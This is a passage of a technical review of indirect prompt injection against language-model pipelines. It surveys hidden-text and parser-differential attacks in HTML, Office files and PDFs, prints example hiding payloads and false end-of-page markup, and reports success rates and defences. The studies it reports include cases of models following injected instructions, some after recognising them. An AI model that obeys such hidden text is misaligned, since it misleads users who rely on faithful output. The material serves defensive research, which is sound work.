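Random assignment gives each method only about 18 pages on average, so the zeros are weak evidence that a method is harmless. How the text was extracted may also explain why the transparent `div` worked and the undisplayed one did not. If the browser script used `innerText`, which omits undisplayed text but keeps transparent text, the transparent instruction would have reached the model twice, the second time in the supposedly visible text.

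Verma and Yadav also measured how similar the two summaries in each pair were. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, the averages were 0.30 for Llama and 0.33 for Gemma. These scores are hard to interpret because a model rarely writes the same summary twice, and the study gives no comparable score for two summaries of the same clean page.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the form in which a model receives a page makes a difference. They took 100 of the instructions they had found on live websites and asked 13 models to summarize each page in four forms, which made 1,300 runs per form:

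| Form of the page | Model followed the instruction | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot from a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Server's full response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models followed hidden instructions most often in plain text, the form that many extractors produce. Small models followed them in 8% of plain-text runs. The researchers suggest that tags, comments and styles contain clues that an instruction was hidden, which are lost when the page is converted to plain text. Most failures happened because a page was too long for the model, but excluding those runs would raise the rate for HTML only to about 1.4%, so they do not explain the difference between HTML and plain text.

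The plain-text figure may even be too low. Conversion to plain text normally drops comments and does not include the server's headers, so some of the 100 instructions were probably missing from the text the models read.

Some models also warned the user that the page contained an injected instruction. Closed-source models did this in 25% of runs and small models in 5%. In six cases, a model identified the instruction and followed it anyway.

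Verma and Yadav's success rates are much higher than those for instructions from live websites, but they used artificial pages and different models. Their pirate instruction was also compatible with writing a summary, whereas many of the live-website instructions were to abandon the task. Neither experiment used a sanitizer, so both tested rendering differences.

### Pages with a sanitizer

Guo and Wei are the only ones of these researchers who put a sanitizer, DOMPurify, between the page and the model. Their benchmark, OpenRAG-Soc, contains 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts, each with a harmless counterpart. The table gives the share of questions for which a model followed the injected instruction:

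| Hiding place | Pages | No defence | Sanitizing | Unicode normalization | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden `span` element | 1,330 | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off-screen | 1,280 | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image alternative text | 1,280 | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA label | 980 | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 1,330 | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
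| Average | | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Unicode normalization replaces unusual characters with standard equivalents. In this pipeline it also removed zero-width characters, which take up no space on screen. In the last column, the model must also cite a passage for every sentence of its answer or rewrite the sentence.

Sanitizing roughly halved the average but made almost no difference for ARIA labels or zero-width characters. Developers of sanitizers such as DOMPurify mainly want to stop scripts, and neither of these can run one:

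```html
<button aria-label="The kettle is green.">Menu</button>
```

A sanitizer built to block scripts has good reason to keep ARIA labels. Browsers never execute them, and deleting one could leave a blind visitor with a button that has no useful name. Zero-width characters are part of the text itself, so rules about elements and attributes do not apply to them.

A hidden `span` is harmless to a browser. Guo and Wei say that their sanitizing step also neutralized hidden and off-screen text, but they do not list the settings. A developer who adds DOMPurify without similar rules for such text should not expect the same improvement.

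The markup was well formed, so this experiment tested hidden text that sanitizers permit. No sanitizer could have stopped every attack, because about half of the pages had a visible instruction. Of the attacks that still worked despite the defences, 49% used plain instructions in the body of the page. Another 31% used zero-width or lookalike characters in code samples, and in the remaining 20% the user's question resembled the injected task.

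In a second test, Guo and Wei used 2,350 pages from real blogs, forums and product documentation. They first inserted the original instructions and then a set that testers had adapted to get past the defences:

| Defence | Original instructions | Adapted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 28.9% |
| Unicode normalization | 19.1% | 22.2% |
| Sanitizing | 12.0% | 15.8% |
| All defences | 4.3% | 5.4% |

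The adapted instructions succeeded more often in every case, but the defences ranked in the same order. The testers seem to have changed the wording and not the markup, so they did not look for inputs that the sanitizer would misparse.

An automatic detector classified whether each answer had followed the instruction. It had an F1 score of 0.90 on 1,200 answers that people also labelled, and its errors were too small to change the ranking of the defences. A greater limitation is that the models were versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 from 2024 or earlier, and current models may respond differently.

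### Models that misjudge where a page ends

If a model receives raw HTML, it has to infer which parts are code, which are text and where the page stops. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, studied this in models that check whether a website is a phishing page, a fake login page that collects passwords. An attacker who controls the site can write false closing tags. This example is based on one of theirs, with the marker sentence in place of the instruction:

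```html
<script>/*＜/script＞</head></html>
==== END HTML ====
The kettle is green.
*/</script>
```

The brackets around the first `/script` are full-width characters used in East Asian typography. An HTML parser does not recognize the result as a tag, so the `script` element continues to the real `</script>` on the last line, and everything before that is a JavaScript comment. Neither a visitor nor the output of an extractor that discards scripts will show any of it. But a model may treat the lookalike as a closing tag and infer that the page has ended, so that the marker sentence appears to come from the developer who wrote the prompt.

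Unlike an HTML parser, a language model has no fixed grammar. It has learned from examples what usually follows a closing tag, and its interpretation may change with a new version, a reworded prompt or another run. A developer can compare an extractor's output with the text from the sanitizer's parser. If a model reads the raw HTML, the developer can only estimate how often it misjudges a boundary.

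A sanitizer that removes scripts would delete the whole example. It would not necessarily delete lookalike tags in an ordinary paragraph, because full-width brackets have no special meaning in HTML and a serializer does not escape them. A later program can even turn them into real tags. NFKC, the form of Unicode normalization in Guo and Wei's pipeline, replaces full-width brackets with ordinary ones. If a pipeline normalizes the page after sanitizing it, the first line below becomes the second:

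```html
<style>＜/style＞The kettle is green.</style>
<style></style>The kettle is green.</style>
```

The sanitizer parsed the marker sentence as part of a stylesheet, but the extractor parsed it as ordinary text. Normalizing the input before sanitizing it avoids this mismatch.

Koide and colleagues also put a false ending inside a hidden element. As printed, their example has the following structure:

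```html
<div hidden><!--></html>
==== END HTML ====
The kettle is green.
<!--></div>
```

A parser that follows the HTML standard keeps the sentence as text inside the hidden `div`, because the early `</html>` does not close the `div`. A sanitizer with the older comment rule would parse the sentence as a comment, the same differential as on the two-line page. The experiment had no sanitizer, so it did not test this differential.

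The main test used 2,000 imitation login pages for ten well-known brands, with 25 different messages in eight locations. Each model received the HTML, a screenshot and the web address. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model gave any answer other than a valid "phishing" verdict, including a refusal or a reply in the wrong format:

| Method | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
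|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 39.9% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 64.7% |
| Detailed prompt | 10.1% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 55.4% |
| InjectDefuser | 0.3% | 26.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |

Without the injected messages, all four models identified every page correctly. The most effective messages gave an innocent explanation for the page, for example that a university had made it for security training. Messages in comments, metadata and invisible elements generally worked better than those in visible text or images. There is no separate result for false closing tags, so their contribution to these figures is unknown.

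InjectDefuser, the researchers' own defence, marks the beginning and end of the page in the prompt with a random identifier. The attacker cannot predict this identifier, so the end of the page is harder to forge. The defence also tells the model to ignore instructions on the page, supplies the real web addresses of known brands and checks the format of the answer. Because the test combined these measures, it does not show how much the random identifier helped.

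The results were similar on real phishing sites. Koide and colleagues added messages to 25 of them, making 225 altered pages. The attacks still succeeded against InjectDefuser in 8.9% of cases with GPT-5 and 48.0% with Llama. This study tested differences between how a page renders and how the model itself reads it.

### Office documents that mislead without instructions

Newer models may be better at ignoring hidden instructions, but that does not help if the extractor gives them the wrong facts. Li built five attacks that work this way, using valid Word, Excel and PowerPoint files.

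Li put a unique string in each part of a test file that can hold text, ran the ten extractors and searched their output for the strings. This is how Li found the 31 places where extractors add invisible text or drop visible text. Some of the ten are default document loaders, which import files into retrieval systems. PowerPoint extractors mostly added text. Microsoft's markitdown, for example, output speaker notes, hidden slides and text beyond the edge of the slide. Word extractors mostly dropped text, such as headers, footers and footnotes.

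Each attack uses a difference of this kind, or a difference in how extractors order and format visible text. The last column gives the success rate over 80 trials:

| Attack | What a person sees | What an extractor may output | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden claim | No security certification | A claim that the organization has one | 65% |
| Omitted footer | A pressure limit of 80 psi | No limit | 58% |
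| Number format | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Reordered text boxes | "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | 50% |
| Hidden prefix | "authorized" | "unauthorized" | 61% |

To reverse the contract clause, Li put each word in its own text box and listed the boxes in the file from right to left. Some extractors follow the order in the file. Others sort the boxes from top to bottom, so Li also placed each box higher than the one to its left, by much less than a pixel. The slide looks like a normal line of text, but both kinds of extractor output the words in reverse order.

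Li tested four chat assistants and four coding agents as they were in October 2026, with ten trials for each attack and product. A trial counted as a success if the response adopted the false version without mentioning any discrepancy:

| Product | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 86% |
| Codex | 82% |
| Claude | 80% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 40% |
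| Claude Code | 24% |
| Antigravity | 22% |

How a tool reads the file seems to matter more than which model it uses. Claude and Claude Code got very different results, as did Gemini and Antigravity, even though each pair shares a developer. Claude Code and Antigravity often unpacked the file and inspected its parts, where they could find the missing footer or the number format. Copilot CLI and Codex usually relied on standard extraction tools.

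A separate experiment confirmed that extraction was the cause. Li asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 the same question, giving them markitdown's output from either an attack file or a clean version. For all four attacks tested, every model gave the false answer in all ten trials with the attack file's text and the correct answer in all ten with the clean text. Li left out the reordered text boxes because the result depends on which extractor processes them.

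The 80 trials for each attack used very few different documents, so the percentages are not estimates for Office files in general. An AI model also judged the chat assistants' responses. Even so, many products failed all ten trials of an attack, which is unlikely to be due to chance or occasional judging errors.

Li calls the problem a parser differential, but by the narrower definition it is a rendering difference. A sanitizer that looks for malicious code or instructions would find neither in these files. It also could not simply reject files that use these features, because real documents use them too. In a sample of 2,229 real documents, 71% of the presentations had speaker notes, 56% of the Word files had footers, and 7% of the spreadsheets had a number format that materially changed a displayed value.

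### Prism

Li's defence, Prism, tries to reconstruct what a person would see and gives only that text to the model. For most content, the file itself contains enough information, and Prism applies a series of operations to the file f:

```
text = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(f)))))
```

The innermost operation, `atoms`, collects every piece of content, and `visible` removes what Word or Excel would hide. Next, `display` applies number formats, so that 1,000,000 becomes $1,000. The last two operations put the pieces in order and write them as text. This part of Prism takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 for markitdown.

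The file does not always determine where text boxes appear or in what order a person would read them. In those cases, Prism renders the document with both LibreOffice and Apple Quick Look, and an AI model transcribes the images. Prism uses the transcriptions if they agree and marks the passage as ambiguous if they don't. This takes about 12 seconds. Almost every presentation needs this step, because 99% of those in Li's sample had several separately positioned pieces of text.

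Prism corrected all five attacks. Li then made 28 more documents, varying the wording, number formats and hiding places. Three models answered questions about each one. All 84 answers were wrong when the models read markitdown's text, and none were wrong when they read Prism's. These variants used only mechanisms that Prism already handled, so they do not show how it would perform against a new kind of attack.

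Prism recovered the intended reading order on all 14 test slides that had a single clear order. A second mode leaves the existing extractor in place and reports where its output differs from Prism's. This mode flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents, but some of those flagged did contain text that a person could not see.

The faster method does not yet support PowerPoint text, or the charts and printed headers in Excel files. It also missed text only half a point high. Li expects the slower method to help with such text because it works from images, but did not test this. Visible text on a page might also influence the AI model that transcribes it, which would give an attacker another way to change the result.

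### Hidden text in PDFs

For PDFs, Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested whether software could detect hidden instructions, not whether a language model would follow them. Their benchmark, CrackedPDFs, contains 29,322 generated files, including 9,774 with hidden text that is invisible, tiny, white or outside the page. The visible pages stay essentially unchanged, so this is another rendering difference.

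PromptGuard, which received only the extracted text, found about 25% of the injected files in the test set. A detector that combined the text with features of the PDF, such as font sizes and positions, found 971 of the 973 injected files but also flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones. The comparison suggests that a check is more effective before extraction than after it, although PromptGuard is a general-purpose classifier and the researchers trained the combined detector on files from the same generator as the test files.

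Such a benchmark can be misleading. A simple classifier that used only the text had a perfect score, apparently because the generator had put fixed marker phrases around the hidden instructions. The researchers removed those phrases before training the combined detector, and also tested it on hiding methods absent from its training data. On hidden acrostics, which spell a message with selected letters, the detector scored the injected file higher than its harmless counterpart in only 42% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing.

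Li cites a study by Liu and Ming that used PDFs in which people saw one text and extractors read another. The study found that the risk depended mainly on how a system processed the file, not on the model.

### How people hide instructions on real websites

The web survey by Khodayari and colleagues shows which of these methods people actually use. In about half of an October 2025 archive from Common Crawl, they confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387 instructions:

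| Location | Instructions |
|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 |
| Ordinary HTML elements | 4,608 |
| Structured data, such as JSON-LD | 1,996 |
| Comments | 675 |
| `meta` tags and page titles | 221 |

About half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, usually in invented fields such as `X-AI`. A server sends these headers before the page itself, and HTML sanitizers and ordinary text extractors never receive them. The model sees them only if a system gives it the server's full response, and models followed instructions least often in that format.

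Most of the instructions in HTML elements were also hard for visitors to see. The researchers loaded the pages in Chrome and classified 2,703 as hidden and only 236 as visible. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that would not load. Many pages combined several hiding methods:

| Hiding method | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Low contrast with the background | 2,397 |
| Another element on top of the text | 1,860 |
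| Position outside the visible part of the page | 1,802 |
| Extremely small text | 1,358 |
| Element one pixel wide or high, or less | 851 |
| `display: none` or `visibility: hidden` | 281 |
| Clipping or masking | 108 |
| Transparent text | 20 |

The first figure probably includes some readable text, since the researchers counted any contrast ratio below 4.5, a common minimum for accessible design. Even so, the methods used on real websites differ from those tested in the laboratory. Verma and Yadav tested transparent text, which websites rarely use, but not low-contrast text. Removing elements with `display: none` would also miss most of these instructions. To detect the more common methods, a sanitizer would often need stylesheets and the page's layout as well as a correct tree.

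Website operators wrote about 78% of the instructions, often to disrupt or identify AI crawlers or to stop them from reusing content. The most common pattern was an instruction to return random numbers. Most of the people responsible do not seem to be trying to steal anything, as only 13 instructions were meant to extract secrets or the model's own prompt. Of the affected Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction at that time.

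The survey has no category for malformed markup. The researchers recorded the element or comment in which their parser found each instruction, so they would have listed a page that exploited a disagreement between parsers under only one parser's interpretation. The survey therefore cannot show whether anyone uses parser differentials against language models on the live web.

Unit 42 describes an attacker who tried to get a scam advertisement for "military glasses" past an AI review system. The page contained 24 injection attempts, including off-screen text, zero-width characters and a script that decoded Base64 instructions after the page loaded. Unit 42 found no confirmed case of such an attack working against a real review system.

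One attempt reported by Unit 42 placed the instruction in a CDATA section inside an SVG drawing. Klein and Johns found sanitizers that misparsed both CDATA sections and SVG, but Unit 42 does not report that a sanitizer had processed the page.

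## Ways to make the sanitizer and the model read the same text

A parser differential needs two parsers, so the most direct fix is to remove one. If the sanitizer passes its sanitized tree to the extractor instead of a string, the extractor doesn't need to parse anything, and both work from the same parse.

### Parsing once and passing on the tree

Sonar similarly advises web developers to sanitize HTML in the visitor's browser, because there is no guarantee that a server will parse the page the same way the browser does. In a language model pipeline, the extractor takes the browser's place, so the sanitizer should run in the same program as the extractor and work on the same parse tree.

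Some browsers now have a built-in sanitizer of this kind, the Sanitizer API. Braun, in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()*, contrasts its main method with the usual way of calling a library. In simplified form:

```js
element.innerHTML = DOMPurify.sanitize(page);
element.setHTML(page);
```

In the first line, DOMPurify parses the page and the browser then parses DOMPurify's output. In the second, the browser parses the page once, removes what the rules forbid and puts the remaining nodes into the element. According to web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API*, the API aims to eliminate double parsing and clarify the parsing context. The browser already knows which element will contain the markup, so a developer cannot accidentally check it as ordinary HTML and then insert it into an `svg` element. Parsing once also eliminates differences in version or settings between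 two parsers, and mutations that depend on serializing the markup and parsing it again.

Chrome shipped an early version of the Sanitizer API in Chrome 105 and deprecated it in Chrome 119 because the specification had changed substantially, according to Chrome for Developers. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) describes Firefox 148 as the first browser with the standardized version, and Web Platform DX's *Sanitizer API* dates that release to February 24, 2026. Chrome and Edge appear to have followed in version 146. web.dev lists both as supporting the API from that version, and Chrome for Developers (2026) included it among the highlights of Chrome 146 on March 10. The Web Platform DX entry lists both browsers as lacking support, which appears to be wrong or out of date. Safari does not support the API yet, although the developers of its engine, WebKit, support the proposal,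 according to Chromium.

The API's purpose is to stop scripts. MDN's *Element* lists what `setHTML` always removes: event handlers and the elements `script`, `frame`, `iframe`, `embed`, `object` and `use`. Hidden paragraphs are not on the list, so a developer who wants to keep them from a model has to write and test a custom configuration. Searchlight Cyber also reported two bypasses of Chrome's built-in sanitizer in May 2026.

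The API is also unavailable on servers, where many pipelines run. Hong, a software developer, objects that sites often sanitize HTML on servers, where JavaScript programs still depend on libraries whose parsers may disagree with browsers. Hong would have liked a simple function that takes a string and returns a string. That would be convenient, but the next program would have to parse the returned string, which brings back the round trip.

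A pipeline on a server can load each page in a headless browser and run both the sanitizer and a JavaScript extractor there, though this requires starting a browser. A Python program can instead parse the page with one library and pass the tree to a sanitizer and an extractor. Both must accept the same kind of tree, which may rule out the best sanitizer or the best extractor.

### Checking the text that the model will receive

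Developers who cannot make the sanitizer and extractor share a parse tree can run the check last, testing P on the extractor's output, M(S(x)). This check finds any forbidden sentence in the output, regardless of how the sanitizer parsed the page.

This works only if nothing changes the text afterwards. The check must run after Markdown conversion, Unicode normalization and any cleanup script that decodes character references. It must also run after retrieval, because one passage may end with "The kettle" and the next may begin with "is green." Each passage alone gets through a phrase filter, but together they form the marker sentence in the prompt. A check on the assembled prompt must run for every question instead of once per document.

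By this stage, the pipeline has usually lost the evidence that a sentence was hidden. An extractor that collects every paragraph produces the same string from both of these lines:

```html
<p>The kettle is green.</p>
<p hidden>The kettle is green.</p>
```

A check that receives only the string must treat the two pages alike, so if it rejects the hidden sentence, it also rejects the visible one.

Structural evidence helps but is not enough by itself. In the PDF benchmark by Thienpreecha and Subramanian, two classifiers that used only structure had F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.65, while the detector that combined structure with text had 0.96.

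Detection is even harder in long texts. In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three detectors on documents and code samples thousands of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text a model processes). DataSentinel and AttentionTracker flagged every clean text. PromptGuard flagged no clean texts, but it missed 50% to 99% of the injected texts, depending on the dataset.

An extractor could preserve some of the evidence by labelling each piece of text:

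```
visible   Café open daily
hidden    The kettle is green.
```

If the extractor labels hidden text, the final check could apply stricter rules to it. The labels would still depend on the extractor's parser and on whether it applied the page's stylesheets.

### Rewriting the page in a smaller format

In 2001, Mark Handley, Vern Paxson and Christian Kreibich proposed dealing with the ambiguities that Ptacek and Newsham had described through traffic normalization, in which a device rewrites incoming traffic before the monitor or the host receives it. If fragments of a message overlap with different contents, the normalizer reassembles them and forwards a single version. If a packet might expire between the monitor and the host, the normalizer raises the limit on how many routers it can cross.

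A sanitizer can do the same by writing its output in a format too simple to misparse. For example, each line could contain a letter for its type, a tab and the text:

```
document → line*
line     → type TAB text NEWLINE
type     → H | P | L
text     → any characters except TAB and NEWLINE
```

H stands for a heading, P for a paragraph and L for a list item. This is a regular language, so it meets the condition that Sassaman and colleagues set for data formats, that developers should be able to decide whether two grammars are equivalent. The café page becomes:

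```
P	Café open daily
P	Tea & cake
```

The format has no comments, attributes, namespaces or character references, so the next program cannot parse them differently. Klein and Johns's proposal to encode all text during serialization is only a partial fix, because the next program still has to parse HTML. Programs can still split lines differently in the small format. Python's `splitlines` function ends a line at several characters besides the newline, including the Unicode line separator, so the format should forbid those too.

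Normalization can damage the content it is meant to protect. In networks, raising the limit on how many routers a packet can pass through interferes with traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on packets expiring. For web pages, this format loses links, tables and code indentation. A developer could add a type for table rows, but each added type gives the next parser more to interpret.

Later programs also depend entirely on the sanitizer's parser to determine what the page contains. If the parser applies the old comment rule to the earlier example with "not" between two comments, the sanitizer outputs "The kettle is green." Every later program then reads that sentence, although the page displays the opposite. A check on the output can catch a forbidden phrase, but it can't detect that "not" is missing from an ordinary statement.

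### Rejecting malformed pages

Many of the published bypasses used markup that breaks the HTML standard, so a pipeline could refuse any page that contains an error. However, Hantke and Stock found at least one security-relevant violation on 68.4% of the popular domains they examined in 2022, down from 74.3% in 2015. At that rate, web developers would take a very long time to fix their pages.

The 68.4% is the share of domains with a violation on at least one page. Hantke and Stock examined about two million pages, up to 100 per domain and about 90 on average, and found violations on 15,337 domains. A strict pipeline would reject less than 1% of the pages if each of those domains had exactly one page with a violation, and a little over two thirds if all their pages had violations and they had the average number of pages. The real figure is probably somewhere between, and would be higher for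 a pipeline that rejected every kind of error. In Ducreux's check of home pages, such a rule would have rejected 87.2%.

A pipeline could instead reject only errors that are rare on ordinary sites. The table gives a selection from Hantke and Stock's results for 23,983 domains over eight years:

| Violation | Domains affected |
|---|---|
| Missing space between attributes | 78.5% |
| Same attribute twice in one tag | 75.1% |
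| Content in the wrong part of a table | 39.6% |
| One form inside another | 7.0% |
| Wrong element inside an SVG drawing | 1.2% |
| Unclosed `textarea` | 0.1% |
| Wrong element inside a MathML formula | 0.01% (three domains) |

Rejecting pages with the last error would block very few pages, and would stop the `<math><style>` example that PHP's older parser parsed incorrectly. Rejecting misplaced table content would block many more, although attackers have used it against DOMPurify. The study did not count malformed comments, so it gives no estimate of how many pages would be blocked by rejecting `<!-->`.

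The checker needs an accurate parser to detect the error. PHP's older parser treats the formula example as an ordinary stylesheet, so it would report nothing wrong. Hantke and Stock also found that the W3C's widely used validator stopped at an input like Heyes's bypass, so it could not report errors later in the page.

Hantke and Stock estimate that automatic repairs would reduce the share of domains with HTML violations from 68% to 37%. One of their methods is to parse the page and serialize it again. This corrects missing spaces, but they note that it can also trigger mutation XSS.

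Strict checking doesn't prevent parsers from disagreeing about valid input. The hidden paragraph inside `noscript` was valid, and the two parsers read it differently only because their scripting flags differed. To prevent this, a developer would have to set the flag the same way in both parsers or ban `noscript`.

### Comparing two versions of the text

A pipeline can also extract the text with two unrelated parsers and compare the outputs. The parsers are unlikely to make the same mistake, so a sentence that appears in only one output is worth checking. The comparison is much less informative if both extractors use the same parsing library, since a bug in the library affects both.

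Most differences have benign causes. In Foley's comparison, Resiliparse included 22.8% of the boilerplate phrases and Trafilatura included 6.6%, so at least 16% of the phrases appeared in Resiliparse's output but not in Trafilatura's, without any attack or parsing error.

A more precise test, based on the definition of a parser differential, is to apply the same extraction rules to the sanitizer's tree and to the tree that the extractor builds from the sanitized string. Any difference between the resulting texts, C(S(x)) and M(S(x)), must come from parsing. The test requires a second extraction and an extractor that can work on either tree.

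Comparing the output with the rendered page also finds hidden text that the sanitizer permits. Thienpreecha and Subramanian cite PhantomLint, which checks PDFs and HTML for text that a model would receive but a person would not see. Li's Prism applies a similar idea to Office files. Such tools can find a paragraph hidden by a separate stylesheet, which comparing trees would miss. But they have to render every document, and many legitimate pages contain text that is not on screen, such as closed menus, inactive tabs and descriptions for blind visitors.

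False alarms would greatly outnumber attacks. Prism's comparison mode flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents, or 2.6%, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian's combined detector flagged 4.0%. Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions on about one web page in 124,000. If the same rates applied to a million web pages:

```
Pages with an injected instruction:   1,000,000 / 124,000 ≈ 8
False alarms at 2.6%:                 about 26,000
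False alarms at 4.0%:                 about 40,000
```

The lower rate would produce more than 3,000 false alarms for each real instruction. These estimates are rough, because the false-alarm rates come from Office files and artificial PDFs, and the survey missed instructions with unfamiliar wording. Even if injected instructions were 100 times as common, over 95% of the alarms would be false.

How disruptive an alarm is depends on the response. Blocking 26,000 harmless pages or asking people to review them would be a serious problem. If the pipeline removes only the sentences that differ between parsers, most of those pages remain usable. However, an attacker could then try to make the pipeline drop a particular sentence, such as a product warning, by getting one parser to treat it as a comment.

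### Testing parsers with generated pages

Developers can look for disagreements before an attacker does. In differential testing, a program generates many inputs and gives each one to two parsers. MutaGen did this for sanitizers and browsers, but it looked for scripts. A test for a language model pipeline would put a marker sentence in each page and compare the text from the two trees:

| In the sanitizer's text | In the extractor's text | Meaning |
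|---|---|---|
| No | No | Both excluded the sentence |
| Yes | Yes | The rules permit it |
| No | Yes | A parser differential exposes it |
| Yes | No | A parser differential removes it |

Sentences in the third row may be hidden instructions. The fourth row matters too, since a missing sentence can change the meaning of the rest. The developer should save each page that causes a disagreement and run it again after every update, because a new version may bring back an old fault.

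A systematic test can cover one character position completely, as tehryanx did by generating 65,536 comments, which revealed the disagreement over `<!-->`. Random generation covers more combinations, but less thoroughly. Klein and Johns needed 14.5 days for their full run, but they tested 11 sanitizers and three browsers, so a developer with one sanitizer and one extractor would have far less to run.

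A clean result has a precise but limited meaning. Suppose a fraction p of the pages that a generator can produce would cause a disagreement. The chance of finding none in n random pages is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none appear, the values of p for which that chance is at least 5% satisfy

```
(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05,   so p is at most about 3/n
```

After 12 million pages without a disagreement, a developer could therefore be 95% confident that p is at most one in four million. But an attacker needs only one page that produces a disagreement, and can choose it deliberately. The estimate also doesn't cover input the generator never produces, such as the control character that exposed the flaw in jsoup.

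When testing finds a differential, someone still has to fix a parser, change a setting or ban the markup involved. Testing is most useful where a pipeline has to keep two parsers, but it can also show whether a shared-tree design uses the same tree throughout.

### Filtering by meaning

All of these methods leave visible instructions in place, because a correct parser should preserve them. Some researchers therefore use language models to find and remove text that would redirect an assistant. Running such a filter on the final text avoids parser differentials, but an attack can still succeed if the filter misclassifies the text.

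PISanitizer, the defence proposed by Geng and colleagues, deliberately tells a small model to obey any instructions in the text. It then measures attention, the weight that the model gives to each input token when it chooses the next token. An instruction that the model is about to follow should receive a lot of attention. The filter works in four steps:

1. It asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do whatever the text says, and stops after one output token.
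2. For each input token, it averages the attention across the parts of each layer, known as heads, and keeps the highest average from any layer.
3. It smooths these scores and joins nearby peaks into groups, since an instruction usually consists of consecutive words.
4. It deletes the highest-scoring group if the score exceeds a threshold, then repeats the process up to five times in case there are several instructions.

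In symbols, if a is the attention from head h in layer l to input token k, and each layer has H heads, the score is

```
score(k) = max over l of ( (1/H) × sum over h of a(l, h, k) )
```

Geng and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on six sets of tasks, including summarizing reports and completing code. The filter reduced the success rate of attacks on a Llama model from 27–100%, depending on the combination of attack and task, to at most 4%. It found about 90% of the injected tokens, and about 80% of the tokens it removed were injected. It removed an average of fewer than one token from each clean text and took about 1.8 seconds per text on a data-centre GPU.

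They also tried six attacks designed to evade the filter. One placed ten copies of the letter X between neighbouring tokens to keep the peaks apart, and another searched automatically for wording that attracted little attention. None succeeded more than 4% of the time. This is better evidence than a test with fixed attacks, but the people who built the defence also designed the attacks.

PISanitizer assumes that documents normally contain information, not instructions. That assumption is a poor fit for recipes, software manuals and especially skill files, whose legitimate instructions might attract the same attention as injected ones. The filter's small model may also miss an instruction written in an encoding that only the larger main model can decode. The original mismatch between two parsers would then recur between two models.

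*PARSE* (Pai, 2026) rewrites the document instead. One model classifies the document's subject and estimates how strongly the text tries to direct the reader. Documents with low scores get a simple paraphrase. For the others, a model scores each sentence as a possible injection and lists the document's facts. A second model then rewrites the suspicious sentences, and a final check confirms that the facts are still there.

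Pai tested PARSE on 122 excerpts from real financial filings, regulations, research abstracts and technical reports. A model had added instructions in the style of each document. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of legitimate tasks that the assistant completed:

| Defence | Attacks succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 91.8% |
| Marking retrieved text with delimiters | 18.9% | 92.6% |
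| Paraphrasing everything | 24.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 18.9% | 64.8% |
| PARSE | 15.6% | 86.9% |

PARSE had the lowest attack rate, but the difference from no defence was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Compared with simple delimiters, it stopped only four more attacks, and the assistant completed seven fewer tasks.

PARSE also sent 59% of the documents to its paraphrasing route, and Pai found no evidence that this route helped. An attacker who knew the system could try to write an instruction mild enough to be sent there, or phrase the instruction as a fact, which PARSE would try to preserve. Pai identifies both possibilities but did not test them.

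### Storing text in an assistant's memory

An assistant with memory may use a page long after it was checked, so the stored record should allow a developer to repeat the check. For each page, it could contain:

```
Original:   the bytes as received, with the server's headers
Text:       the exact characters that passed the final check
Software:   versions of the parser, sanitizer, extractor and filter
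Settings:   encoding, scripting flag and sanitizer rules
Notes:      links to any summaries the assistant made from the page
```

The headers matter because they may name the character encoding. The original should be stored separately, where neither the assistant nor its search index can read it. Keeping it takes space and may preserve personal information, but a developer needs it to find out what a corrected parser would have produced. The links to notes help with removal because deleting a page does not delete a summary that repeats its hidden instruction.

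A system that stores the approved text and uses it unchanged does not need a new check when its extractor is upgraded. A system that stores sanitized HTML and extracts the text for each question needs to check the same HTML again, because the new extractor can expose text that the old one dropped. For example, Storchaka's change to Python's parser can expose a sentence that older versions treated as part of a comment inside an `iframe`.

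| Change | If the system stores approved text | If the system stores sanitized HTML |
|---|---|---|
| New extractor, parser or setting | Check any newly extracted text | Check every page before its next use |
| Security fix in the sanitizer | Process the originals again | Process the originals again |
| New rules for forbidden text | Check the stored text | Extract and check the text again |
| New language model | Check again if it can decode more | Check again if it can decode more |

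Repeating a check need not take much money or time. Pai runs PARSE when a document enters the collection and estimates the cost at about one cent per document. At 1.8 seconds each, PISanitizer would take about five hours to process 10,000 texts on one graphics processor. PARSE also saves each sentence's score, which could help a developer decide which documents to examine first.

Later programs should treat approved text as plain characters and never parse it as markup. Suppose a programming tutorial displays a comment literally, and the final check approves this text:

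```
The kettle is <!-- not --> green.
```

A plain-text note might read `The kettle is <!-- not --> green.`, where the characters `<!-- not -->` are part of the sentence. If a memory program later parses the note as HTML, those characters become a comment, and an extractor outputs "The kettle is green." Decoding the note until nothing changes would not prevent this, because the note contains no character references.

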